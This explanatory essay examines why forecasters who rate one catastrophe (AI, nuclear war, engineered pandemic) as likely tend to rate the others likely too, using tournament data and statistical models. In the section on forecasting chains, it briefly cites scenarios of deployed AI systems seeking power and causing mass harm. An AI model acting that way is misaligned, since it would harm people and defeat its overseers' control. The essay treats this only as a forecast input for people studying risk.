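# Why forecasts of different catastrophes rise and fall together: worldview and disagreement about AI, nuclear and biological risk

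## What does it mean for risk forecasts to be correlated across people?

Cross-risk correlation means that people who give a higher probability to one catastrophe also tend to give higher probabilities to others. A catastrophe forecast is the probability that someone gives to a humanity-scale disaster, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, within a stated period. The philosopher Toby Ord published a widely quoted table of such forecasts in *The Precipice* (2020), but they are one man's estimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gathered forecasts more systematically through the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants gave probabilities for AI, nuclear and biological disasters, wrote out their reasons and spent four months trying to persuade one another. FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who gave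 higher estimates for AI also gave, on average, higher estimates for the other two.

It seems odd that one person's estimates of nuclear, biological and AI risk should all be high and another's all low, because the three dangers have different causes. A nuclear war depends on leaders, arsenals and false alarms. An engineered pandemic needs a laboratory, someone with the skill to make a pathogen and the malice or carelessness to release it, and a disease that spreads too fast for the response to contain. A catastrophe caused by AI depends on how capable the systems become and whether anyone can still correct them. Someone who knows a great deal about missile warning may know nothing about virology. If people worked out each estimate from the particulars of each danger, we would expect many forecasters to be high on one risk and low on another.

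### Correlated events and correlated estimates

People use "correlated risks" to mean two different things, which are easily confused. In the first sense, one event makes another more likely. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, FRI's research director, describes how a war between major powers could set off a crash AI programme like the Manhattan Project, and how better AI could then raise the risk of a biological disaster.

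A forecaster can express such a link with a conditional forecast, a probability given on the assumption that something else happens. Suppose she puts a great war at 5% and a catastrophic pandemic at 2%. If she thinks the two are unrelated, she must put the chance of both at 5% × 2%, or 0.1%. If she instead thinks the chance of the pandemic given a war is 10%, the chance of both is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. Both calculations use only one person's forecasts.

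Cross-risk correlation, by contrast, requires several forecasters but does not require the events to be linked. The figures below are five invented forecasters' probabilities of a catastrophe from each source by 2100.

| Forecaster | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pathogen | Nuclear war, same figures reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Ben | 0.5% | 1% | 0.3% | 10% |
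| Chloe | 2% | 4% | 1% | 3% |
| Dev | 10% | 3% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Elsa | 20% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Ana is lowest and Elsa highest in all three main columns, but Chloe and Dev swap places on nuclear war. A rank correlation measures how similar the order of people is in two columns. It is 1 when the order is the same and 0 when the order in one column gives no guide to the order in the other. For AI and nuclear war it is 0.9. It would still be 0.9 if all five people believed that the three disasters were independent of one another.

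The last column has the same five nuclear estimates, assigned to different people. The median (the middle value) is still 3%, but the rank correlation with the AI estimates drops to zero. Most such forecasts reach the public as lists of group medians, so readers can't tell from them whether the forecasters' views are correlated. To check, they would need each person's answers to every question.

A link between two events can also make forecasts of them correlate across people. Suppose two forecasters agree that a great war would raise the chance of a catastrophic pandemic from 1% to 10%, but one puts the chance of war at 1% and the other at 20%. Their overall pandemic estimates are then about 1.1% and 2.8%. Their disagreement about war carries over to pandemics, but the gap shrinks from a factor of 20 to about 2.5. Links between events alone would have to be very strong to produce correlations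 as high as those in the table.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with FRI, lists biological and nuclear weapons among the means by which participants thought an AI system might kill on a large scale. A forecaster who imagines such a disaster could count it twice, once as an AI risk and once as a biological or nuclear risk.

### Whose numbers, and of what kind

Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to read off a frequency, as an insurer can with house fires. The figures are subjective probabilities, which measure how strongly a person believes that something will happen, given what that person knows. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, use the term for the XPT's figures. One traditional way to pin such a number down is a choice between gambles. Someone who believes in a 2% chance should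 not care whether a prize depends on the event or on drawing one of two red balls from an urn of a hundred. (The device creaks a little here, as a prize is worth nothing to the winner after the end of the world.)

Two people can hold very different subjective probabilities without either making an arithmetic error, and the outcome may do little to show whose forecast was better. If no catastrophe happens by 2100, both the person who said 1% and the person who said 10% will have considered that the likely result. Karger also acknowledges in Rodriguez and Harris's interview that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of such low probabilities well, since most of the evidence on good forecasting comes from questions where the true answer lies between 20% and 80%. FRI could not wait until 2100 to score forecasts, so for questions about dates after 2030 it rewarded intersubjective accuracy,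 meaning how well a forecaster predicts other participants' forecasts.

Those participants were either superforecasters or domain experts. A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of very accurate forecasts on questions that resolved within about two years. The name comes from earlier tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who also helped design the XPT. A domain expert is a specialist in AI, biological, nuclear, climate or general existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute had two independent analysts decide who qualified, based on applicants' publications and work history, and a third settle disputes. Whether someone counts as a domain expert depends on the question, so a specialist in nuclear weapons is a domain expert on nuclear war but an educated outsider on AI.

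The expert groups were small, with about 30 people for AI, 14 for biosecurity and around ten for nuclear weapons. Some participants also doubted how expert they were. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, thought he knew as much about AI risk as any specialist he dealt with and noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a fraction of the participants. Neither the experts nor the superforecasters had a tested record on forecasts that run to the end of the century, and it is hard to see how anyone could have one yet.

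Both groups used fixed definitions. The XPT defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population below 5,000. With some 8 billion people alive, a catastrophe would mean more than about 800 million deaths. Economist Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites an estimate of about 10 million excess deaths from covid-19 in 2021, roughly an eightieth of that threshold.

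The choice of threshold can reverse the ranking of two risks. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster thought nuclear weapons more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%) but much less likely to cause extinction (0.074% against 0.38%). Other work uses different thresholds. Ord's figures concern the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a follow-up to the XPT by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, asked about "existential catastrophe", meaning either extinction or a collapse in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below 1 million, for a million years. Before comparing two people's forecasts, one has to check that they answered the same question.

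### Why small probabilities call for ratios

A rise from 0.1% to 1% adds 0.9 percentage points and a rise from 1% to 10% adds 9, but both multiply the probability by ten. A logarithmic scale shows equal ratios as equal distances, so the two rises are the same size on it. The base-10 logarithms of 0.1%, 1% and 10% are −3, −2 and −1.

Such a scale suits forecasts of catastrophe because they vary so widely. The published estimates of extinction or existential catastrophe from AI that Hadshar collects run from 0.0005% to 10%, a factor of 20,000, though their definitions and end dates differ. On a chart marked in percentage points, estimates of one in 1,000 and one in 200,000 would almost overlap, even though the people who made them disagree by a factor of 200.

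Which of two disagreements is larger can depend on whether they are measured in percentage points or as ratios. Karger gives the XPT's overall figures for extinction by 2100 as 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, and for catastrophe as 20% and 9%. The gap on catastrophe is larger in percentage points (11 against 5), but the experts' figure is six times the superforecasters' for extinction and only a little over twice theirs for catastrophe.

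The choice between percentages and logarithms also affects how much each person contributes to a correlation, even when the coefficient barely changes. In the invented table, the ordinary correlation coefficient between the AI and nuclear war forecasts is 0.91 on percentages and 0.93 on logarithms. On percentages, Elsa alone supplies 72% of the sum used to calculate the coefficient. On logarithms, her share falls to 37%, while Ana's rises from 17% to 46%. With raw percentages, one or two very worried people can therefore create most of a correlation in a small group, while differences among forecasts below 1% have little effect.

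Ratios are unsuitable for some comparisons of risk. Estimating how many lives a policy would save in expectation requires percentage points, because cutting a risk from 10% to 1% does ten times as much good as cutting it from 1% to 0.1%, though both are tenfold reductions. A forecast of exactly zero can't be put on a ratio scale because zero has no logarithm. Ratios also mislead near certainty. They make 90% and 99% look nearly alike, though the chance of escaping the catastrophe is ten times smaller at 99%. Statisticians often compare odds when probabilities are this high.

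### Worldview, regulation and resilience

A worldview is a set of general beliefs about how the world works that a person applies to many separate questions. For example, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the people in their study who were sceptical of AI risk tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. Because that assumption isn't specific to AI, it would just as readily lower their estimates of the risk of a pandemic or a war.

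Two general beliefs matter most for explaining why people who give higher forecasts for one catastrophe tend to give higher forecasts for others. One is about how likely governments, companies and international bodies are to stop a known danger before it causes a catastrophe (regulatory effectiveness). The other is about how well society limits the damage and recovers once a harmful event has begun (societal resilience).

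If an inspector finds a faulty seal in a laboratory that works with a dangerous virus, and the authorities close the room before the virus gets out, that is effective regulation. If nobody inspects, a technician carries the infection home, and quarantine and vaccines hold the outbreak to a few thousand deaths, regulation has failed but resilience has limited the harm. Regulation acts before the virus escapes and resilience acts afterwards, whoever provides them, so a vaccine stockpile counts as resilience even if a government bought it. A person may trust one and not the other, for example by expecting that officials will miss the leak but doctors will cope with the outbreak.

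Both beliefs appear in the arguments about AI that Hadshar summarises. XPT teams disagreed about whether regulation would reduce the risk. Some participants also argued that, once a catastrophe had begun, people would defend themselves, and that millions live so remotely that an AI system would have little reason to spend the resources needed to kill them.

The main hypothesis is that forecasts of different catastrophes rise and fall together because people differ in how much they trust institutions to prevent disasters and society to withstand them. Karger raises it in Rodriguez and Harris's interview as one possible explanation for the correlations in the XPT.

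Several things other than worldview could explain why people who give high forecasts for one catastrophe also give high forecasts for others. One is beliefs specific to AI, if people who expect very powerful systems soon also expect those systems to make wars and pandemics worse. Another is response style, since a person who habitually gives high or low numbers will do so for every risk, whatever they believe about the world. The organisers may also have recruited some forecasters from circles that worry about every catastrophe and others from circles that worry about none.

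## Do people who expect one catastrophe also expect the others?

In the XPT, people who expected one catastrophe also tended to expect the others. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) describes the tournament's risk forecasts as "highly correlated across topics". In Rodriguez and Harris's interview, Karger says he knew of no earlier systematic attempt to ask many experts from different fields about all these risks together, so the evidence depends a good deal on how FRI collected these forecasts.

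### How the tournament ran

The tournament lasted from June to October 2022. The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, listed AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war as the topics and included questions about applicants' views on existential risk. About 500 people applied. The final 169 were either 89 superforecasters and 80 experts or the reverse. FRI's posts give both versions, but the difference is too small to affect anything below. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample, meaning FRI took qualified people willing to spend four months on the project rather than drawing names at random from a defined profession.

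Participants first made forecasts alone. In the second stage, FRI put superforecasters and experts into separate teams to discuss and revise their forecasts. In the third, it merged superforecaster teams with expert teams. In the fourth, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again. Participants explained their reasoning throughout, writing about five million words in total. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports that they typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise.

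Participants had 59 questions. (FRI counts 172 in its later review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, presumably because it treats each date as a separate question.) Everyone had to answer the core questions on existential risk, most of which asked for probabilities by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as the cost of the largest AI training run. Making the core questions compulsory helps in measuring how forecasts of different risks correlate, because participants couldn't answer only about the dangers that already worried them. FRI also spent about six months on definitions, some three pages long, so that people who disagreed would be disagreeing about the same event.

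Paying for accuracy is straightforward when the outcome will be known soon. For these questions, FRI set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, under which people maximise their expected reward by stating what they actually believe. For the long-run questions, it rewarded intersubjective accuracy, which is how well people predict others' answers. It asked each person for their own forecast and for predictions of the superforecasters' and experts' answers. FRI had some evidence that this works. In an experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people who had to predict superforecasters' answers to short-run questions did about as well as people paid according to the true outcome, and both groups did better than people with no incentive.

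However, forecasters earned nothing for their personal forecasts, which supplied most of FRI's headline figures. Someone who habitually gave a high forecast for every disaster therefore lost no money by it. Cash prizes also went to the comments and explanations that teammates voted most useful, which rewarded good arguments more directly than accurate forecasts.

### The gap between experts and superforecasters, risk by risk

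The median expert was more worried overall than the median superforecaster, but the gap varied widely between risks. The figures below are for extinction by 2100 and come from Karger's interview and the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. In the AI and nuclear war rows, the experts are specialists in that risk.

| Cause of extinction | Superforecasters | Experts | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
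|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.62 | 7.9 |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.48 | 7.4 |
| Asteroids and other non-human causes | about 0.004% | 0.004% | about 0 | about 1 |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% | 5 | 6 |

In percentage points, the gap on AI is more than five times the gap on nuclear war. FRI therefore describes the two groups as furthest apart on AI and most similar on nuclear war, which would suggest that beliefs about AI explain the disagreement. But the gaps are nearly equal as ratios, with the experts' forecasts about 7.9 times as high on AI and 7.4 times as high on nuclear war. That looks more like a general difference in outlook that raises the experts' forecasts by about the same factor whatever the danger.

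The ratios are weaker evidence for a general outlook than they seem, because the expert figures in each row come from different people. AI specialists supplied the figure for AI and nuclear specialists supplied the one for nuclear war, so it may be that no one gave a high number for both. The table could look the same if specialists tend to rate the danger they study highly and all the others much as superforecasters do.

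Karger draws a stronger conclusion from the row on asteroids. He had thought that domain experts might give higher estimates for every risk, perhaps because they have less practice with small probabilities. But their estimates of extinction from natural causes were almost the same as the superforecasters', so they can't simply have been inflating every number. That seems right, but the test is limited because asteroids have left a record from which anyone can work out a rough frequency, which leaves pessimists little room to give a higher estimate. A fairer control would be a danger with no track record and no connection to human institutions, but it is hard to think of one.

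Engineered pathogens are harder to include in the comparison because the main tournament did not ask about extinction from them. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an independent analysis of the forecasts, explains that the funders worried about information hazards (knowledge that could help someone do harm, such as a detailed account of how a pathogen might kill everyone). The superforecasters' median for this risk is still available, at 0.01%, compared with 0.074% for nuclear war. The difference would be invisible on a chart that also showed the experts' 3% for AI, but the nuclear figure is more than seven times the pathogen figure, a ratio about as large as the one between specialists and superforecasters on AI. The tournament did ask about catastrophes, and the superforecasters' median was 0.8% for one caused by an engineered pathogen and 4% for one caused by nuclear war.

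Ord ranked these two dangers the other way round. He put the existential risk from engineered pathogens at about 3% and from nuclear war at 0.1%, with AI at 10%. His definition is broader and his period runs to 2120, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, his estimates are higher than the median superforecaster's on all three risks, by a factor of 26 for AI, about 300 for pathogens and only 1.4 for nuclear war. One forecaster can therefore give higher estimates than another for every danger even if they rank the dangers differently. Cross-risk correlation concerns only whether forecasters who give higher estimates for one danger also do so for the others.

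### How strong is the correlation?

FRI had everyone's individual answers, but in its announcement it describes the correlation without giving a coefficient. It also doesn't specify there whether it compared all the participants together or the experts and superforecasters separately, whether it used percentages or logarithms, or which stage's forecasts it analyzed.

Whether FRI pooled the groups matters most. Suppose that half the participants are superforecasters and half are experts, that the experts' forecasts are centred eight times higher on both AI and nuclear war, and that within each group a person's AI forecast gives no clue to her nuclear forecast. Pooling the two groups still produces a positive correlation, because a person with a high AI forecast is more likely to be an expert, and experts are higher on nuclear war too. On a logarithmic scale the coefficient is

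(d/2)² ÷ [(d/2)² + s²]

where d is the distance between the centres of the two groups (0.9 for a factor of eight) and s is the standard deviation inside each group. If s is 1, meaning that people typically sit a factor of ten above or below their group's centre, the coefficient is only 0.17. To reach 0.7, s would have to be about 0.3, so that people typically sat within a factor of two of the centre.

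Individual participants differed by far more than the groups' medians, which were eightfold apart. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that between 3% and 6% of answers to four extinction questions were exactly zero, and that superforecasters gave 25 of the 31 zeros. Among the non-zero forecasts for AI, the geometric mean (an average taken on the logarithmic scale) is a risk of about one in 18,000 per year, and the 5th percentile is about one in 80 million. So one in twenty of these forecasts was at least 4,500 times lower than the average.

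Individuals varied so much that the difference between experts and superforecasters probably can't explain a high correlation by itself. People must also have given consistently high or low forecasts relative to others in their own group. This inference assumes FRI used logarithms or ranks, since a few very worried participants can dominate a coefficient calculated on raw percentages. Karger also mentions that specialists in the same field had more similar beliefs than specialists in different fields, which would add some clustering that the two-group calculation leaves out.

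Most forecasters who gave a probability of zero presumably meant "astronomically unlikely", but zeros have to be left out of any calculation that uses logarithms. To be consistent, a person who gives zero for extinction from all causes must also give zero for each cause. One participant, commenting under Astral Codex Ten's post on the tournament, recalled a teammate who believed extinction couldn't happen unless God decided to end the world. That teammate's forecasts would be among the lowest for every cause, for a reason unrelated to regulators or vaccine stockpiles.

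Forecasts within a group vary widely, even though the published confidence intervals look narrow. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that, for extinction from any cause, the upper end of the 95% interval was only two to five times the lower end, depending on the group. Those intervals show how precisely the sample locates a group's median, and they can be narrow even when the group's members disagree widely.

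Separate correlation coefficients for each kind of specialist would be of limited use, since some of the groups were tiny. With ten people whose forecasts were unrelated, chance alone would produce a correlation above 0.63 or below -0.63 about one time in twenty. With 169 people, the threshold falls to 0.15. Forecasts from the later stages are also harder to interpret, because teammates had been arguing with one another for weeks. If those discussions made one team more pessimistic about every risk and another team less so, the correlation would rise even if nobody had started out consistently high or low. The private forecasts from the first stage would give a cleaner test.

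The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, had the XPT report reviewed. Its evaluators also asked for more statistical metrics and inference, which estimates how far a result could be due to chance. In a comment under FRI's announcement, the Unjournal wrote that it later used Claude 4.5, an AI model, to compare the report with the version published in a journal in 2025. The comparison indicated that FRI's researchers had not followed this suggestion. The Unjournal acknowledged that the evaluators or the model may be mistaken, or that the changes may not have been warranted.

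### What FRI makes of it

The correlation is one of Karger's favourite findings from the tournament. Rodriguez suggested to him that it might be a flaw, and added climate change to the list of risks whose forecasts moved together. Karger replied that participants seemed to hold an underlying belief about how fragile or resilient the world is, and that this belief shaped their forecasts for each danger. He accepted that some people may be far too optimistic and others far too pessimistic, but he did not think it possible to separate that from the idea that the risks themselves are linked.

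His other suggestion is that a single belief about AI raises people's forecasts of biological and nuclear disaster too. FRI could test this by comparing forecasts for 2030 and 2100. The median expert expected advanced AI in 2046 and the median superforecaster in 2060. If beliefs about AI produce the correlation, then forecasts of nuclear and biological disaster should be much less correlated for 2030 than for 2100, at least among people who thought in 2022 that advanced AI was decades away. A general belief about fragility should produce a correlation at both dates.

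The correlation did not extend to everything participants forecast. FRI compared the third of its sample most worried about AI with the third least worried, and their median forecasts on short-run questions hardly differed. People with high forecasts of catastrophe were therefore not just giving high answers to every question. The comparison is imperfect because many of the short-run questions asked for a date or a sum of money, which a habit of overstating tiny probabilities wouldn't affect. Forecasts also differed by how well participants predicted other people's answers, with the best predictors giving lower probabilities for every source of catastrophe and extinction.

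### Four months of argument

Exchanging facts brought people only a little closer together, though it should have done more if they disagreed mainly because some of them lacked facts about missiles or viruses. In the private first stage, the AI specialists' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap more than halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to about 2.6, but the ratio fell only from 12 to 8. Both medians went down, so the superforecasters moved away from the position the specialists were defending.

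Karger hesitates to call even this change persuasion. Its p-value is below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the calculation treats the forecasts as independent, which they aren't, because the forecasters had spent weeks in the same discussions. The news may also have contributed, if specialists became a little less worried when they saw more people taking AI safety seriously.

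About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If a group's more worried members stop answering, its median can fall without anyone changing their mind. Karger believes those who left would not have revised their forecasts much anyway. He still considers the dropout rate a big problem for measuring changes of belief, though not for the overall level of the forecasts.

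Karger and colleagues conclude that neither side substantially changed the other's views. They note that this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesian agents, who revise their probabilities in proportion to the strength of new evidence. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, particularly on questions too distant for them ever to face being proved wrong. Neither group had an obvious reason to defer to the other, either. When FRI later scored 38 near-term questions, the two groups had done about equally well overall (*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*).

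Karger thought some of the conversations he watched were excellent, while others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". Some arguments were unlikely to change anyone's mind. For example, an expert would cite Ord's book as the basis for a forecast, and a superforecaster would reply that the book was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. Conversations went better when someone pointed to a specific consideration that the other person had overlooked.

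One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) announcement, complained of spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast. Feedback often took more than a week, and by then the participant had forgotten the details. The dozen other team members were mostly anonymous. Another participant repeatedly wanted to set up calls and doubted that written comments were adequate for such a complicated subject. Karger now thinks that FRI asked too many questions and should have given the debates more structure.

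The failure to converge is consistent with the worldview hypothesis but is only weak evidence for it. If forecasts rest on a general belief about how well the world copes with danger, facts about one danger should do little to change them. But tired people exchanging notes with strangers would also have changed their forecasts very little.

### Other surveys that cover several risks

FRI asked several hundred members of the public, recruited through the survey-participant website Prolific, about the same existential risks. Their median estimates were 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause, both between the superforecasters' medians and the experts'. Because each person answered about several risks, the answers could show whether people with no stake in the debate also give consistently high or low estimates. But Karger discusses only the medians, which depended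 enormously on how FRI worded the question.

Before the tournament, Karger had found a conference survey in which people quickly wrote down forecasts on various topics, and papers and policy reports that mostly dealt with one risk at a time. FRI's next large project, a survey of 100 experts on nuclear risk, covers only that risk in more depth, so it can't show on its own whether the same people also fear pandemics and AI.

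In the tournament's own surveys, FRI instead asked participants how they would divide money and researchers' time among the dangers. Because giving more to one danger leaves less for the rest, the answers can't show how worried participants were overall, but they do show priorities, and the two groups had similar ones. In surveys at the start and end of the tournament, both gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of the time of 100 new researchers. But the superforecasters put nuclear war first when FRI asked at the end how they would divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks.

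## How could beliefs about regulation and resilience produce the correlation?

A catastrophe usually needs several things to go wrong in turn, and whatever the danger, a forecaster's trust in institutions affects how likely she thinks some of them are. If she expects the authorities to fail to contain an engineered pathogen, and has as little confidence in the people who oversee AI laboratories and nuclear arsenals, she will also give higher forecasts for AI catastrophe and nuclear war.

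In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), the Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps enough people alive to rebuild. Extinction requires all three to fail, so its probability is the product of the three chances of failure, and halving any one of them halves the risk. The researchers wanted to work out which defences deserve money, but they also point to weaknesses, such as bad global governance, that lower the defences against many dangers at once. Two forecasters who disagree about how bad global governance is would therefore have a reason to disagree about all those dangers.

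### A model with three stages

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. It divides the chain a little differently, so that regulation and resilience have one stage each:

probability of catastrophe = h × f × g

Here h is the chance that a hazard arises by 2100. The hazard might be an AI system capable of killing on a vast scale, a laboratory-made virus with the same potential, or a crisis serious enough to end in nuclear war. f is the chance that institutions fail to contain the hazard once it exists, and g is the chance that this failure then grows until it kills more than 10% of humanity. Someone who thinks regulation is effective gives a low f, and someone who thinks society is resilient gives a low g.

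Most of the arguments that Hadshar collects from XPT teams fit one of these stages. Some teams doubted that AI would keep improving as developers added computing power and data, which concerns h. Some argued for a low f because they expected people to keep AI away from critical systems, since handing over control would look too risky. Others thought that the logistics of killing so many people would be extremely hard, which lowers g.

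Suppose two forecasters, Maria and Tom, agree about every hazard. Maria thinks institutions fail half the time and that a fifth of those failures become catastrophic, so f is 0.5 and g is 0.2. Tom puts f at 0.2 and g at 0.05.

| Danger | Chance that the hazard arises | Maria's forecast | Tom's forecast | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.6 | 6% | 0.6% | 10 |
| Engineered pathogen | 0.4 | 4% | 0.4% | 10 |
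| Nuclear war | 0.3 | 3% | 0.3% | 10 |

They disagree by a factor of 2.5 about institutions and a factor of 4 about resilience, so their forecasts for every danger differ by a factor of ten. Neither opinion is extreme. In percentage points, they look furthest apart on AI, as the XPT's experts and superforecasters did, even though they have no disagreement specific to AI.

If Maria and Tom also disagree about the AI hazard, with Maria putting it at 0.9 and Tom at 0.3, her AI forecast rises to 9% and his falls to 0.3%. The ratio between their AI forecasts is now thirty, while the ratios for the other two risks stay at ten. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of their disagreement about AI comes from their beliefs about institutions, which they apply to every danger, and the remaining third comes from their beliefs about AI itself.

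Some people do build forecasts this way. Hadshar cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who multiplied four probabilities to estimate the risk of very costly misbehaviour by AI systems by 2070. He gave 65% to capable, planning systems becoming feasible and affordable, 80% to strong incentives to deploy them, 40% to safe systems being much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and 65% to some deployed systems then seeking power in ways that do, say, over $1 trillion of damage. The product is about 14%. Someone who halved each number would get less than 1%. Carlsmith's question about how hard it is to build safe AI has no close counterpart for nuclear war, so people could disagree widely about the probabilities in a chain like his without disagreeing about nuclear risk.

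### From shared beliefs to a correlation

Maria and Tom are only two people, and their forecasts line up perfectly because they agree about so much else. With many forecasters, it is easier to take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. Each person's forecast for each danger is then a sum:

log estimate = risk average + shared belief + individual remainder

The risk average is the typical forecast for a given danger and is the same for everyone. The shared belief is how far a person's view of institutions and resilience lies above or below the typical view, and it raises or lowers all of that person's forecasts by the same ratio. The remainder covers everything else specific to that person and danger, such as an unusual opinion about missile warning systems. Statisticians call this a one-factor model because one quantity, the shared belief, accounts for everything a person's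 forecasts have in common.

Suppose that the remainders are unrelated to one another and to the shared belief. Two dangers then vary together only through the shared belief, so their covariance is its variance, V. Each forecast also varies because of the remainder, with variance R. The correlation between any two dangers is

V ÷ (V + R)

If the shared belief and the remainder have equal variance, the correlation is 0.5. It rises to 0.75 if the shared belief has three times the variance of the remainder, and falls to 0.25 if the remainder has three times the variance of the shared belief. The average forecast for each risk doesn't affect the correlation, so forecasters can all agree that nuclear war is more likely than an engineered pandemic and still have highly correlated forecasts. The two-group formula for pooling experts and superforecasters is a special case in which group membership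 is the only thing that people's forecasts share.

A correlation of 0.5 allows for many exceptions. If both sets of forecasts follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, people whose AI forecasts are ten times the typical figure would typically give nuclear forecasts only about three times the typical figure (the square root of ten). Some of these people would still be less worried than average about nuclear war.

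*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) describes the tournament's correlation as strong among domain experts, so it can't come only from the difference between experts and superforecasters.

Even a very high correlation would not identify the shared belief, because pessimism about regulators and pessimism about resilience both raise all of a person's forecasts. A tendency to give high numbers would raise them too. Careless answers would add unrelated variation to the forecasts and hide part of the correlation. Telling these explanations apart requires looking at which forecasts move together.

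### What each explanation predicts

Beliefs about regulation should mainly affect forecasts of disasters that people cause, since an inspector can, for example, close a dangerous laboratory. They can also affect forecasts of natural disasters, because Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that even natural risks depend partly on human defences. Governments could scan for asteroids and try to deflect one, so someone who expects them not to do this well should give a slightly higher forecast of an asteroid disaster. It is hard to see, however, what a regulator could do about a supervolcano or a stellar explosion.

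Beliefs about resilience should affect natural disasters too, because a ruined harvest kills people whether soot from burning cities or ash from a volcano blocked the sun. They should also affect the share of catastrophes that end in extinction. To get a forecast of extinction, one multiplies h × f × g by a further term, x, for the chance that a catastrophe leaves too few survivors. Dividing the extinction forecast by the catastrophe forecast gives

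(h × f × g × x) ÷ (h × f × g) = x

This share depends on how well people survive the worst disasters, because the hazard and the effect of regulation cancel out. If Maria and Tom disagreed only about regulation, the share would be the same for both of them.

Beliefs specific to AI should affect AI forecasts and, more weakly, forecasts of anything that AI could cause. Suppose a quarter of the pathogen risk in Tom's forecast comes from AI systems helping people design viruses. If he tripled his estimate of the AI hazard, that quarter would triple and his pathogen forecast would rise by half, but his asteroid forecast would not change.

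A further test is to compare people who gave the same AI forecast. If the correlation comes entirely from beliefs about AI, and the AI forecast captures those beliefs well, then among these people pathogen and nuclear forecasts should be unrelated. A shared belief about institutions or resilience would leave some correlation. When all three pairs of dangers correlate at 0.5, the correlation between the pathogen and nuclear forecasts, holding the AI forecast fixed, is

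(0.5 − 0.5²) ÷ (1 − 0.5²) = 0.33

Anyone with the individual XPT answers could calculate this in a few minutes.

| Forecast | If people differ about regulation | If people differ about resilience | If people differ about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| Engineered pandemic or nuclear war | Differs | Differs | Differs only as far as AI could cause it |
| Natural pandemic | Differs little | Differs | Differs little |
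| Asteroid or supervolcano | Differs little or not at all | Differs | Same |
| Share of catastrophes that end in extinction | Same | Differs for every danger | Differs for AI and what AI could cause |
| Pathogen and nuclear forecasts among people with the same AI forecast | Correlated | Correlated | Unrelated |

### Asteroids and natural pandemics

Published figures from the tournament allow a rough check of some of these predictions. XPT participants forecast the chance that a natural event such as an asteroid impact, solar flare or supervolcano would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. Clancy reports that the third of respondents most worried about AI put this chance at 0.14%, while the least worried third put it at 0.01%.

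A fourteenfold gap is hard to explain by beliefs about AI or regulators. It also shows more than the comparison between experts and superforecasters, whose median forecasts of extinction from natural causes were almost the same. Sorting people by how much they worry about AI cuts across those two groups, and it brings out a difference that their medians conceal. (Clancy takes the gap as a sign of bias, which depends on whether such beliefs ought to carry over between dangers.)

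Disagreement about resilience could account for some of this gap, since food reserves would affect how many people survive a supervolcano. But the disagreement would have to be very large to account for all of it. If the least worried third thought that 5% of such disasters would go on to kill a tenth of humanity, the most worried third would have to think 70%. Disagreement about resilience may explain even less of the gap for large asteroids. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge that an impact bad enough to cause a catastrophe would very probably cause a global one at once, and that people could do little to limit it. Either the two groups also disagree about how often these events happen, or something other than regulation, resilience and AI is raising the worried group's estimates.

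Pandemics offer a closer comparison, because quarantine, hospitals and vaccines work against both natural and engineered pathogens. If experts worry more than superforecasters about engineered pathogens because they doubt those defences, they should worry more about natural ones by a similar ratio. In the post-tournament surveys that Clancy reproduces, the experts' median probability of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen by 2100 was 4% and the superforecasters' was 0.85%, a ratio of 4.7. For natural pathogens, the medians were 1.5% and 1%, a ratio of 1.5. So most of the gap on engineered pathogens seems to come from different views about laboratories, malice and the pathogens themselves.

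The same comparison gives a different result for smaller pandemics. Forecasters in the main tournament estimated the chance that a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100. The experts' median was 10.25% for an engineered pathogen and 8.14% for a natural one, while the superforecasters' medians were 4% and 3.62%. The experts' medians were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high, close enough that doubts about resilience could explain most of both gaps. But there were so few biosecurity experts that a handful of different answers could move any of their medians.

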